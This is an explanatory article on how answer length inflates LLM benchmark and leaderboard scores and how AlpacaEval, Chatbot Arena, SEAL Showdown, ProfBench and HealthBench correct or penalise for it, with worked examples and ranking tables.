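Subtracting *b* × length leaves only *a* × knowledge. This removes the effect of habit, as it should, but it also removes *bc* × knowledge, the part of a model's advantage that comes from having more to say. The over-correction disappears only if *c* is zero, meaning that knowledgeable models write no more than others, or if *b* is zero, meaning that extra words don't raise the score.

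The analyst also has to estimate *b*. Fitting a line to the average lengths and scores of different models overestimates it if the more knowledgeable models write more, because the slope then includes the direct benefit of knowledge to the score. Correcting for length with that slope removes even more of the real difference.

### How to tell them apart

One way to separate the effect of length from differences in knowledge between models is to change how much the same model writes. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested two models on the same cases with three prompts that produced different amounts of text, then fitted a line to each model's average lengths and scores. Each model's knowledge is the same under all three prompts, so differences in knowledge between models cannot make the slope steeper.

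The slope still includes the effect of any useful content a model adds when it writes more. Applying it to another model assumes that the other model would gain as much from writing more. If a model wrote 80 words about ibuprofen because it had no more useful information to give, the correction would credit it for content it could not have produced. Ideally, researchers would vary the length of every model's answers in the ranking.

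Human grades can help separate a judge's preference for length from quality that people also recognize. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether model judges favor their own answers, judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association effectively disappeared once the researchers accounted for human scores of the same answers. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about software code, length still explained a small share, about 3%, of the variation in the gap between model and human scores. Model judges were harsher than people overall, but mostly on short answers. On average, they scored answers under 100 words 4.85 points lower than the human graders did, and answers of 100 to 300 words 1.16 points lower.

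Those two results suggest that judges mostly reward length for the same reasons people do. But in the Rwandan study by Williams and colleagues, some judges gave long answers far more extra credit than clinicians did. People may also overvalue length, and comparing judges' grades with human grades would not reveal a bias that both share.

Another option is to add a scorer that does not reward length. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) did this in a study that suppressed signals associated with empathy inside Gemma, Google's open model. The score GPT-4o gave Gemma for cognitive empathy, the understanding of another person's situation, fell by 0.40. After the researchers adjusted for length, the fall was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

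By itself, that result could mean that GPT-4o gave lower scores mainly because the answers were shorter, or that Gemma expressed less empathy because it wrote less. The researchers also used a classifier that does not reward length, and its scores still fell after the adjustment, so shorter answers were not the whole explanation. The researchers note that the adjustment cannot rule out other changes in the text, because the intervention changed the length.

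The most direct test is to vary content and wording separately, as Soumik did with shortened and padded answers. *Penalizing Length* (2025) applies the same approach to automatic measures of translation quality.

### Length in research, law, finance and consulting tasks

Four benchmarks of professional work differ in how much they publish about answer length.

| Benchmark | Answer lengths published | Analysis of length |
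|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics (Sharma and colleagues) | average and spread for each system | correlation with score within each system |
| PRBench (Akyürek and colleagues) | average for each model, in a plot | plot of score against length, with no correlation or corrected ranking |
| GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues) | none | none |
| ProfBench (Wang and colleagues) | average for each model | one model tested at three verbosity settings |

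#### Research reports

The three systems that Sharma and colleagues tested rank in the same order by report length and by score. Gemini's reports averaged 7,519 words and scored 67.7%, OpenAI's averaged 6,270 words and scored 66.4%, and Perplexity's averaged 1,829 words and scored 56.6%. This is weak evidence that length decided the order, because two unrelated rankings of three systems match by chance one time in six.

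Within each system, the correlation between length and score was at most 0.28, so length accounts for no more than about 8% of the variation in a system's scores. The correlation was lowest for Perplexity. Sharma and colleagues lean towards the explanation that fuller reports meet more criteria.

The citation figures fit that explanation. Gemini had 111 citations with 81% accuracy, and Perplexity had 31 with 90%. Gemini therefore had about 90 accurate citations to Perplexity's 28, but also about 21 inaccurate ones to Perplexity's 3. Gemini's longer reports offered more useful support and more mistakes, so a rubric that mainly gives points for support will favor them. The comparison can't show how Perplexity would have scored if it had written 7,500 words.

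#### Law and finance

In PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues measured length by counting only letters and digits, since most answers contain formatting marks. GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the longest answers, nearly twice as long as the best answers. GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro ranked first on the hardest questions in both fields, so the models that wrote the most did not rank highest.

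Kimi K2 Thinking scored about as well on finance as Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4 Fast, but its answers were much shorter. It also finished in the top three for supplemental insight, which rewards relevant material beyond the main question, so a short answer can evidently contain plenty of such material. But the plot cannot show whether Sonnet 4.5 would still have scored as well as Kimi if it had written less.

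#### Work products from 44 occupations

Character counts would be a poor measure of many GDPval answers, because models submit slide decks, spreadsheets and other files. Only one of Patwardhan and colleagues' experiments is relevant to verbosity. They prompted GPT-5 to be comprehensive without extra words, to keep the message accompanying its files to four sentences, and to check the layout of its work before submitting it.

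The experts' preference for GPT-5's work rose by 5 percentage points. Shorter text may have helped, but so may the layout instructions, which got rid of black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. The ranking could also reflect length, layout or accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 came first and did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. The prompts and reference files for 220 tasks are public, so others could run the models again and measure the length of their answers.

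#### Finance, consulting and science

ProfBench provides the best evidence of the four. In Wang and colleagues' main table of 28 models, the rank correlation between average answer length and score works out to 0.19, about what chance typically produces with that many models. That small link depends on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout, which wrote the shortest answers and scored the lowest. Without them, the correlation is −0.01.

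Models that write about the same amount can score very differently. OpenAI's o3 averaged 4,158 characters and scored 61.4%, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 4,223 and scored 39.4%. GPT-5-nano wrote more than twice as much as o3 and scored 11 points lower.

Wang and colleagues suggest that length might explain why the version of Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning beat the reasoning version. The first wrote 11,167 characters and scored 49.3%, while the second wrote 4,757 and scored 44.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, scored higher when it wrote less. With reasoning turned on, its reports shrank from 24,167 to 10,058 characters, and its score rose from 46.6% to 49.4%. Reasoning and length changed together in both cases, so neither comparison isolates the effect of length.

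To isolate it, they ran GPT-5 at three verbosity settings with the same reasoning effort.

| GPT-5 verbosity | Average characters | Overall score | Physics | Chemistry | Finance | Consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,732 | 62.2% | 42.9% | 66.4% | 60.7% | 78.7% |
| Medium | 5,388 | 65.2% | 49.9% | 69.0% | 63.8% | 78.0% |
| High | 7,133 | 66.3% | 49.8% | 71.1% | 65.6% | 78.7% |

GPT-5 gained about 1.8 points per 1,000 additional characters between the low and medium settings, but only 0.6 between medium and high. The gain also varied by field. The finance score rose by 4.9 points from the lowest setting to the highest, while the consulting score did not change.

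The 3-point difference between low and medium is very unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues call the effect minimal because it is typically within the standard deviation of the scores, but that standard deviation describes how much single runs vary. Each score is an average of 16 runs, which varies less than a single run.

They also attribute Haiku's score of 27.6% to its short reports, which averaged 1,784 characters. If Haiku gained from length at the rate GPT-5 did between low and medium, doubling the length of its reports would add only about 3 points. That would still leave it below Llama 4 Scout, which scored 35.4% with reports about twice as long as Haiku's. Very short reports may gain faster, but Haiku would need a gain several times larger to reach the middle of the ranking.

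Whether a few points matter depends on which models are being compared. At low verbosity, GPT-5 writes shorter reports than o3, its closest rival, and still scores slightly higher, so length does not explain its first place. In the middle of the ranking, eight models score between 53.4% and 54.9%, with average lengths from 4,068 to 11,400 characters. Going from low to medium verbosity raises GPT-5's score by twice the gap between the highest and lowest of those eight. If they respond to length as GPT-5 does, making their reports equally long could easily change their order.

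## How do preference leaderboards correct for length?

Leaderboards built on votes usually don't control the length of the answers, but their designers can estimate how the votes would have gone if both answers had been equally long. They use logistic regression, which works like the Bradley–Terry model but can include influences on a vote other than the models' strengths. The chance of winning is still 1 / (1 + e^−total), but the total is now the difference in the models' strengths plus a term for the difference in the answers' lengths. The designers fit all the terms to the votes, then rank the models by their strengths alone.

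### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In AlpacaEval, the set of general instructions that Hu and colleagues used, GPT-4 Turbo both writes the baseline answers and judges the comparisons. For each instruction, the judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The designers did not correct for length at first because, in the data they had analyzed, people showed a similar preference for longer answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models proved able to exploit the judge's preferences in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

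Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For model *m*, baseline *b* and instruction *x*, their total is:

total = (θ*m* − θ*b*) + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + (ψ*m* − ψ*b*) × γ*x*

The first term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second, φ measures how strongly length is linked to winning for this model. The tanh function keeps the length difference between −1 and 1, so additional length matters less and less. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, and two becomes 0.96. The third term allows for the baseline being better at some instructions than others, such as coding tasks. γ*x* is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ values describe how much difficulty affects each model.

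The table gives worked examples for three instructions, using invented numbers. The model's general advantage is −0.4, φ is 1, and the standard deviation of the length difference is 300 characters.

| Length difference, characters | Model term | Length term | Instruction term | Chance of winning | Chance with length term set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +600 | −0.40 | +0.96 | +0.30 | 70% | 48% |
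| +300 | −0.40 | +0.76 | 0.00 | 59% | 40% |
| −150 | −0.40 | −0.46 | −0.30 | 24% | 33% |
| Average | | | | 51% | 40% |

The model's raw win rate against the baseline is 51%, but its length-controlled win rate is 40%. The correction raises the model's chance of winning on the third instruction, where its answer was shorter than the baseline's.

The length-corrected score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models changes a score of 40% to 60%. Most other corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose these properties.

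Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together, then fit the other terms for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. Because θ already accounts for a model's overall performance, they estimate the length effect, φ, by comparing the model's relatively long answers with its relatively short ones. This avoids treating better models' general tendency to write more as an effect of length. But if a model's answers exceed the baseline's by nearly the same amount every time, the length term barely changes and the regression can't separate length from quality.

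### Asking for brief or detailed answers

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to answer normally, as concisely as possible without leaving out necessary information, or in as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates of four of the six models.

| Model | Raw: detailed | Raw: normal | Raw: concise | Controlled: detailed | Controlled: normal | Controlled: concise |
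|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 50.0% | 22.9% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6% | 18.3% | 13.7% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2% | 15.8% | 9.4% | 33.8% | 30.2% | 21.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 30.3% | 25.3% | 18.2% |

Before the correction, asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised it above the normal versions of GPT-4 and Mixtral. Across all the models tested, the correction cut the variation in win rate between the three prompts from about a quarter of the average win rate to a tenth. It also changed the order of the four normal versions, moving Mixtral from second place to fourth.

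The correction removed almost all the variation for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one. The correction may have been too weak for Claude, or its detailed answers may have been better. GPT-4 Turbo lost 8 points when it was brief and gained less than 2 when it was detailed, which would make sense if brevity removed useful content and the extra detail added little.

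The corrected ranking also agreed better with human votes. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Arena's ranking was not yet corrected for length, so it included any preference voters had for longer answers. The better agreement therefore suggests that the GPT-4 judge had given length more weight than those voters did.

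Many models changed rank after the correction for length. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 56% of the baseline's length, rose 20 places. Claude 3 Opus, at 68%, rose five. Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, an open model whose answers averaged 123% of the baseline's length, fell eight. Open models trained on human preferences tended to lose the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. Near the bottom of the ranking, however, a small change in win rate could move a model many places. Guanaco-13B dropped 12 places when its win rate fell from 3.5% to 3.0%.

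### Gaming the correction

Developers can exploit a correction for length. They could cut a model's answers to a few characters, except for good ones about as long as the baseline's. Because the short answers lose and the equal-length ones win, the regression then predicts that the model would do very well if all its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model before attributing it to length. This lowered the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the raw win rate, and hardly affected ordinary models.

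They also tried two simpler corrections. One averages a model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter answers. Truncated answers gained 40.8 points under that method, because very few of them were longer than the baseline's and the average relied heavily on those few. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It was harder to game, with a gain of 3.6 points, but its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.96 and it left more variation between the concise and detailed prompts.

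### Style control in Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced its own correction in August 2024. In *Does style matter?*, LMSYS investigated why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude ranked lower than many users expected.

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains its advantage over Elo. If the language models have fixed true strengths, Bradley–Terry estimates from the full set of votes converge on those strengths, while Elo's constantly updated ratings do not.

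Style control adds four differences between the answers to the difference in strength:

total = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × bold text + γ₄ × lists

For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 2% between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 33% between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescales the features so that one unit is one standard deviation, which makes their coefficients comparable.

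The fitted coefficient for length was 0.249. If two equally strong models use the same formatting and their answers differ in length by one standard deviation, the longer answer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or 56% instead of 50%. This is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on Arena's rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, so a one-standard-deviation difference in any one of them raises the chance of winning by less than one percentage point.

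When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so probably much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length. In MedArena, where clinicians voted, formatting affected the votes but length had close to no effect. The size of a fair length correction may therefore depend on who is voting.

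The regression estimates a separate strength for each model, so the length coefficient depends mainly on whether A beats B more often when A's answer is longer than usual relative to B's. A positive coefficient would not arise just because stronger models write more. The coefficient also doesn't show which models gain from length, since that depends on how much each one writes. The next table shows some models' positions in the overall ranking under different corrections. Models whose ratings are too close to separate can share a position.

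| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had shared sixth place ended up as many as 14 positions apart after the correction. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS corrected for length alone and eight when it corrected for formatting alone, although length had a much larger coefficient. Opus presumably differed from its rivals more in formatting than in length. ChatGPT-4o-latest came first in every version of the ranking, corrected or not.

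Rankings also changed a lot on difficult prompts, which are closer to professional work. There, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to seventh, while GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to 11th.

### How Arena corrects its rankings now

Chatbot Arena has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Its *FAQ* still describes a Bradley–Terry model extended for style control, and LMArena released the code publicly in *Arena-Rank*. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

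According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search ranking's default switched in August 2025 to the plain Bradley–Terry model, which omits the correction, because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. Arena treats this as an exception, which suggests that the other three rankings use the correction by default.

Arena has also extended the method beyond length and formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the features. In May 2026, Arena began including votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias.

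Rankings for professional work appeared in November 2025. The Expert ranking uses the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning, and eight occupational rankings cover fields such as law and government, medicine and healthcare, and business and finance. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, an analysis of the Expert ranking, used style-controlled scores. Style-controlled scores also appear to be available for the occupational rankings, because the style-controlled text data are divided by category. However, Arena's guide to these rankings (2026) does not mention style control, so anyone reading the legal or medical ranking should check whether its scores are style-controlled.

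The occupational categories sort prompts rather than voters, so a vote on a legal question may come from a lawyer, a student or a tenant with a dispute, who may want different amounts of detail. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analyzed over 100,000 votes from another leaderboard and found that people in different professions prefer different models. A length coefficient estimated from everyone's votes may therefore be wrong for a particular profession.

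The choice of prompts can greatly affect rankings even after style control. In LMArena's data from December 2025, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts, 1465 to 1460. On expert prompts, Opus led by 105 points, 1545 to 1440, which corresponds to Opus winning about 65% of votes between the two. Style control had already adjusted for length and formatting, so those features are unlikely to explain most of the reversal.

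The top models' scores are close enough that the exact size of the length correction matters. On November 22, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points, and the tenth model had 1,501 (Arena, 2026). If length still affected scores as much as it did in 2024, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations in length would have an effect equal to that 26-point gap.

### SEAL Showdown

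Scale AI, a company that provides data for training and testing AI, launched another leaderboard in 2025. Users of its chat application can talk to any of several models, and the application occasionally offers a second, anonymous answer from a different model. Users can pick the answer they prefer, call both good or call both bad.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a strong link between answer length and votes. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Of the voters, 88.6% had a college degree, so the preference isn't limited to people with little schooling. But these raw percentages don't separate length from quality, since the models that wrote much more may also have given better answers.

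Scale AI's regression accounts for which models wrote the two answers, whether the user was already talking to one of those models, and the differences between the answers in tokens, number of formatting elements and loading time. Preference still rose with length, formatting and, surprisingly, loading time. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but acknowledges that something missing from the regression could explain all three links.

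The next table shows how each correction changes the ranking. A model's position is one plus the number of models whose ratings are clearly higher, so ties are common.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
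| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

Correcting for length changed which model ranked first. The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the correction. With all three corrections, GPT-5 Chat scored 1,112.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,059.8, which gives GPT-5 Chat about a 57% to 58% chance of winning a vote between them.

o3 gains from the formatting correction partly because its answers often lacked the markup that the chat application turns into headings and bold text, so they looked plainer than its rivals' answers. Removing that disadvantage makes sense in a study of how well models reason, but someone choosing a chat application might prefer to keep it in the score, because users would see the plain text every day.

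### Can the correction remove real thoroughness?

Over-correction can affect rankings based on votes too. Suppose models A and B write equally long answers to half of all prompts, and each wins 50% of those votes. On the other half, A writes twice as much and wins 80%. A's overall win rate is 65%. If we fit a style-controlled model to these votes alone, it attributes A's entire advantage to length and gives A and B equal strength.

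That result is wrong if A wrote more on those prompts because it could supply information that B could not. AlpacaEval's instruction term can account for some of that advantage if many models also beat the baseline on the same instructions. Arena's style-control formula has no such term.

LMSYS acknowledges that anything that makes an answer both longer and better can inflate its length coefficient, because it observes answer lengths rather than assigning them. It gives the example of a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem, which adds words and may also improve the answer. LMSYS planned randomized trials to measure the effect of length directly.

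Correcting for loading time in Showdown carries the same risk. Scale AI found that Claude's extended-thinking versions beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts but were also slower. Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh. If the extra time produced better answers, the correction removed some of that improvement along with any preference for slower responses. Hard prompts were rare in Showdown but may be common in professional work, where this kind of correction could do more harm.

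The designers also disagree about length's causal role. LMSYS calls it a confounder, though it says that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator. They deliberately remove whatever part of a model's advantage comes through length, so some over-correction follows from what they set out to measure.

Dubois and colleagues give practical reasons for correcting for length. People read a leaderboard as a comparison of models, so a short instruction to write more should not change the order. The corrected scores also matched human votes better. These are good reasons to correct scores for general chat, but weaker reasons to do so for a legal memo or a treatment plan. Dubois and colleagues tested the correction only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions, and they list as a limitation its assumption that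 answers should be compared at equal length.

A professional may not want to compare models at equal length. A lawyer who needs a complete list of risks will receive the model's actual memo, not a hypothetical one as short as its rival's. If one model always writes much more than the other, there may also be no equal-length comparisons to check the predicted preference against. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the length effect, which differs across the three leaderboards. In AlpacaEval the effect levels off, in Arena it depends on the relative difference in length, and in Showdown each additional token counts the same. To address what users want, LMSYS treats style and substance as separate qualities and shows readers the ranking with and without the correction.

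## Do medical rankings survive a length penalty?

Benchmarks that grade each answer separately can correct for length more simply than preference leaderboards do, by subtracting points for every character above a set length. OpenAI does this with two of its own medical benchmarks. It publishes each model's raw score, average answer length and adjusted score, so anyone can recalculate the ranking under a larger or smaller penalty.

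### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

HealthBench (2025) consists of 5,000 conversations about health in several languages, and a model has to write the next reply in each. OpenAI built it with help from 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Introducing HealthBench*. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. In a sample item from UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a guide to running the benchmark, an answer earns 5 points for explaining why the patient needs insulin.

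GPT-4.1 was the judge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

HealthBench also has two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard contains conversations that models handled badly, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians agreed were important.

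HealthBench Professional (2026) tests how well language models help clinicians at work. OpenAI selected its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a model (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, *MDIA*, 2026). Of these, 236 ask for advice about care, 147 involve research and 142 involve writing. In 191 of the 525 cases, the clinician was trying to provoke a bad answer. The benchmark uses the same scoring rule as MA-Bench.

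Rubrics of this kind can push models towards longer answers, as Mahmoud and colleagues found when they trained a model on medical rubrics.

### How the penalty works

OpenAI gives its reasons for the penalty in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI accepts that longer answers may contain more useful information, but warns that clinicians and patients may find needlessly long ones less useful. It also warns that developers could raise their scores by lengthening answers without making a model safer or more helpful.

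The adjustment uses the length of the final answer in characters:

adjusted score = raw score − rate × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them, at a rate that depends on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Points per 500 characters | Change for a 4,000-character answer | Change for a 1,000-character answer |
|---|---|---|---|
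| HealthBench | 2.99 | −12.0 | +6.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | −15.7 | +7.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | −5.9 | +2.9 |

GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 4,222 characters on HealthBench, 2,222 above the reference length. At 2.99 points per 500 extra characters, it loses 13.3 points, and its score falls from 64.2 to 50.9.

OpenAI estimated the rates by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how scores changed with length, assuming a straight line. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the system card, describes the method. As in the evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning, this keeps differences in knowledge between models from affecting the slope, but the slope still includes the value of useful content that a model adds when it writes more.

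If a model gains 2.99 points on HealthBench by writing 500 more characters, the length penalty cancels the gain, whether the extra text is padding or a warning about a drug interaction. The penalty rate reflects how many points OpenAI's models gained per extra character, not how much the extra text helps a patient.

The linear penalty is also doubtful for very long and very short answers. When Wang and colleagues varied GPT-5's verbosity on ProfBench, the second increase in length raised the score only about a third as much per character as the first. If gains on HealthBench level off in the same way, the penalty is too large for very long answers such as GPT-5.1's. The formula would also give an empty answer on HealthBench Hard a bonus of 15.7 points, compared with GPT-5.1's adjusted score of 25.4.

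### Eight models, two very different results

The system card gives scores for eight OpenAI models on both benchmarks.

| Model | HealthBench raw | Characters | HealthBench adjusted | Professional raw | Characters | Professional adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 |
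| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 3,618 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 3,389 | 55.7 |

On HealthBench, the length penalty moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last and Sol from seventh to a tie for second. The raw and adjusted rankings are practically unrelated (rank correlation 0.06). On HealthBench Professional, all eight models keep their places.

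The contrast arises mainly because the models that wrote more on HealthBench also scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between length and raw score across the eight models. A length penalty therefore tends to take more points from the models with higher raw scores. On HealthBench Professional, the correlation between length and raw score is −0.48, which chance could easily produce with eight models. GPT-5.1 wrote the most there and scored the lowest, while Sol wrote the least and scored the highest, so the penalty widens the gap between them.

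Whether a ranking survives also depends on the gaps between the models' raw scores. On HealthBench, raw scores differ by at most 8.8 points, but the length adjustment differs by 14.7 points between the models with the longest and shortest answers, more than enough to reverse their order. On HealthBench Professional, raw scores differ by up to 16.1 points and the adjustment by only 4.8.

The Professional ranking survives even at HealthBench's rate of 2.99, which is twice the Professional rate. The only change is that GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 swap places.

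In HealthBench's raw ranking, older models that write more outrank newer models that write less. A lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain Sol's low position, because Sol beat GPT-5.1 by 16 points on HealthBench Professional with answers a third shorter. GPT-5.1's long answers on HealthBench may still have given patients more of the information they needed.

The adjusted HealthBench ranking isn't very informative either, since seven of the eight models score within 3.7 points of one another. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, where differences between the best models are mostly random, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. OpenAI reports that gains on the Professional version predicted gains in its other internal tests much better.

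The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), a group of researchers that compares AI models for healthcare, came to a similar conclusion in *InclusionMed*. It ran eight models from seven families on HealthBench and dropped the benchmark because the standard deviation of the models' scores was no more than 4 points. For OpenAI's eight models, the standard deviation of the adjusted scores works out to 2.2 on HealthBench and 7.0 on HealthBench Professional.

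The correlations also depend on which models are ranked. The August update adds four models, most of which write short answers and score low on HealthBench with or without the adjustment. With all twelve models, the correlation between raw and adjusted HealthBench rankings rises from 0.06 to 0.51, although GPT-5.1 still falls ten places. On HealthBench Professional, the correlation is 0.99 because only two pairs of neighboring models swap places.

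### The penalty at which two models change places

A reader who doubts OpenAI's rate can ask how large the penalty has to be before one model overtakes another. Suppose model A writes more than model B and has a higher raw score. Their adjusted scores are equal when the difference in penalties matches the difference in raw scores, which happens at this rate:

break-even rate = 500 × (raw score of A − raw score of B) ÷ (length of A − length of B)

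A ranks higher below this rate, and B ranks higher above it. The reference length of 2,000 characters does not appear in the formula because changing it would shift every model's score by the same amount and leave the order unchanged.

For GPT-5.1 and Sol on HealthBench, the break-even rate is 500 × 8.6 ÷ 2,458, or about 1.75 points per 500 characters. OpenAI's rate of 2.99 is well above that, so this reversal would hold even if the estimate were considerably off. The order of Sol and Terra is far less certain. Their break-even rate is 2.98, almost exactly OpenAI's rate, so they tie.

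The next table shows how the HealthBench ranking changes with the rate.

| Points per 500 characters | First place | GPT-5.1's position | Sol's position | Correlation with raw order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-5.1 | 1 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 2 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 7 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 2.99 (OpenAI's rate) | GPT-5 | 8 | tied for 2 | 0.06 |
| 4 | Sol | 8 | 1 | −0.60 |

GPT-5.1 loses first place at a rate of 0.42 and drops to last at 2.18. GPT-5 then leads until Sol overtakes it at 3.29, only 10% above OpenAI's figure. The system card gives no margins of error for its rates, so readers can't tell whether a difference of that size is plausible.

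A length penalty cannot put a model ahead of one that scores higher with shorter answers. On HealthBench Professional, Sol has the highest score and the shortest answers of the eight models, and GPT-5.1 has the lowest score and the longest answers, so they stay first and last at any penalty rate. As the rate rises, the first models to swap places are GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, at 2.31. OpenAI uses a rate of 1.47, so its penalty does not change the ranking.

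Eight models form 28 pairs. On HealthBench, the model with the longer answers has the higher raw score in 26 of them, so a large enough length penalty could reverse nearly every comparison. On HealthBench Professional, the model with the longer answers has the higher raw score in only nine pairs.

The break-even rate does not account for noise in the published averages. A gap of a few tenths of a point between two models may be noise, whatever the penalty rate.

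### Gains that appear only after the adjustment

Adjusting for length can reverse a ranking. OpenAI says that Sol performs better than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Hard. Sol's length-adjusted score is higher (33.1 vs. 31.5), but its raw score is lower (31.1 vs. 33.8).

Whether that counts as progress depends on what Sol left out. Its answers averaged 538 fewer characters, and it lost 2.7 points. That is about 2.5 points per 500 characters, less than the 3.9 that OpenAI's models typically lose when they write less on this benchmark. The averages are consistent with Sol cutting mostly unnecessary text, but also with it dropping some useful points and making up for part of the loss with greater accuracy.

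A second case appears in the August update. OpenAI writes that the new version of Luna improved on GPT-5.5 Instant in every health evaluation.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 Instant, raw | Luna (August), raw | GPT-5.5 Instant, adjusted | Luna (August), adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.9 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 53.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 21.3 | 24.9 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
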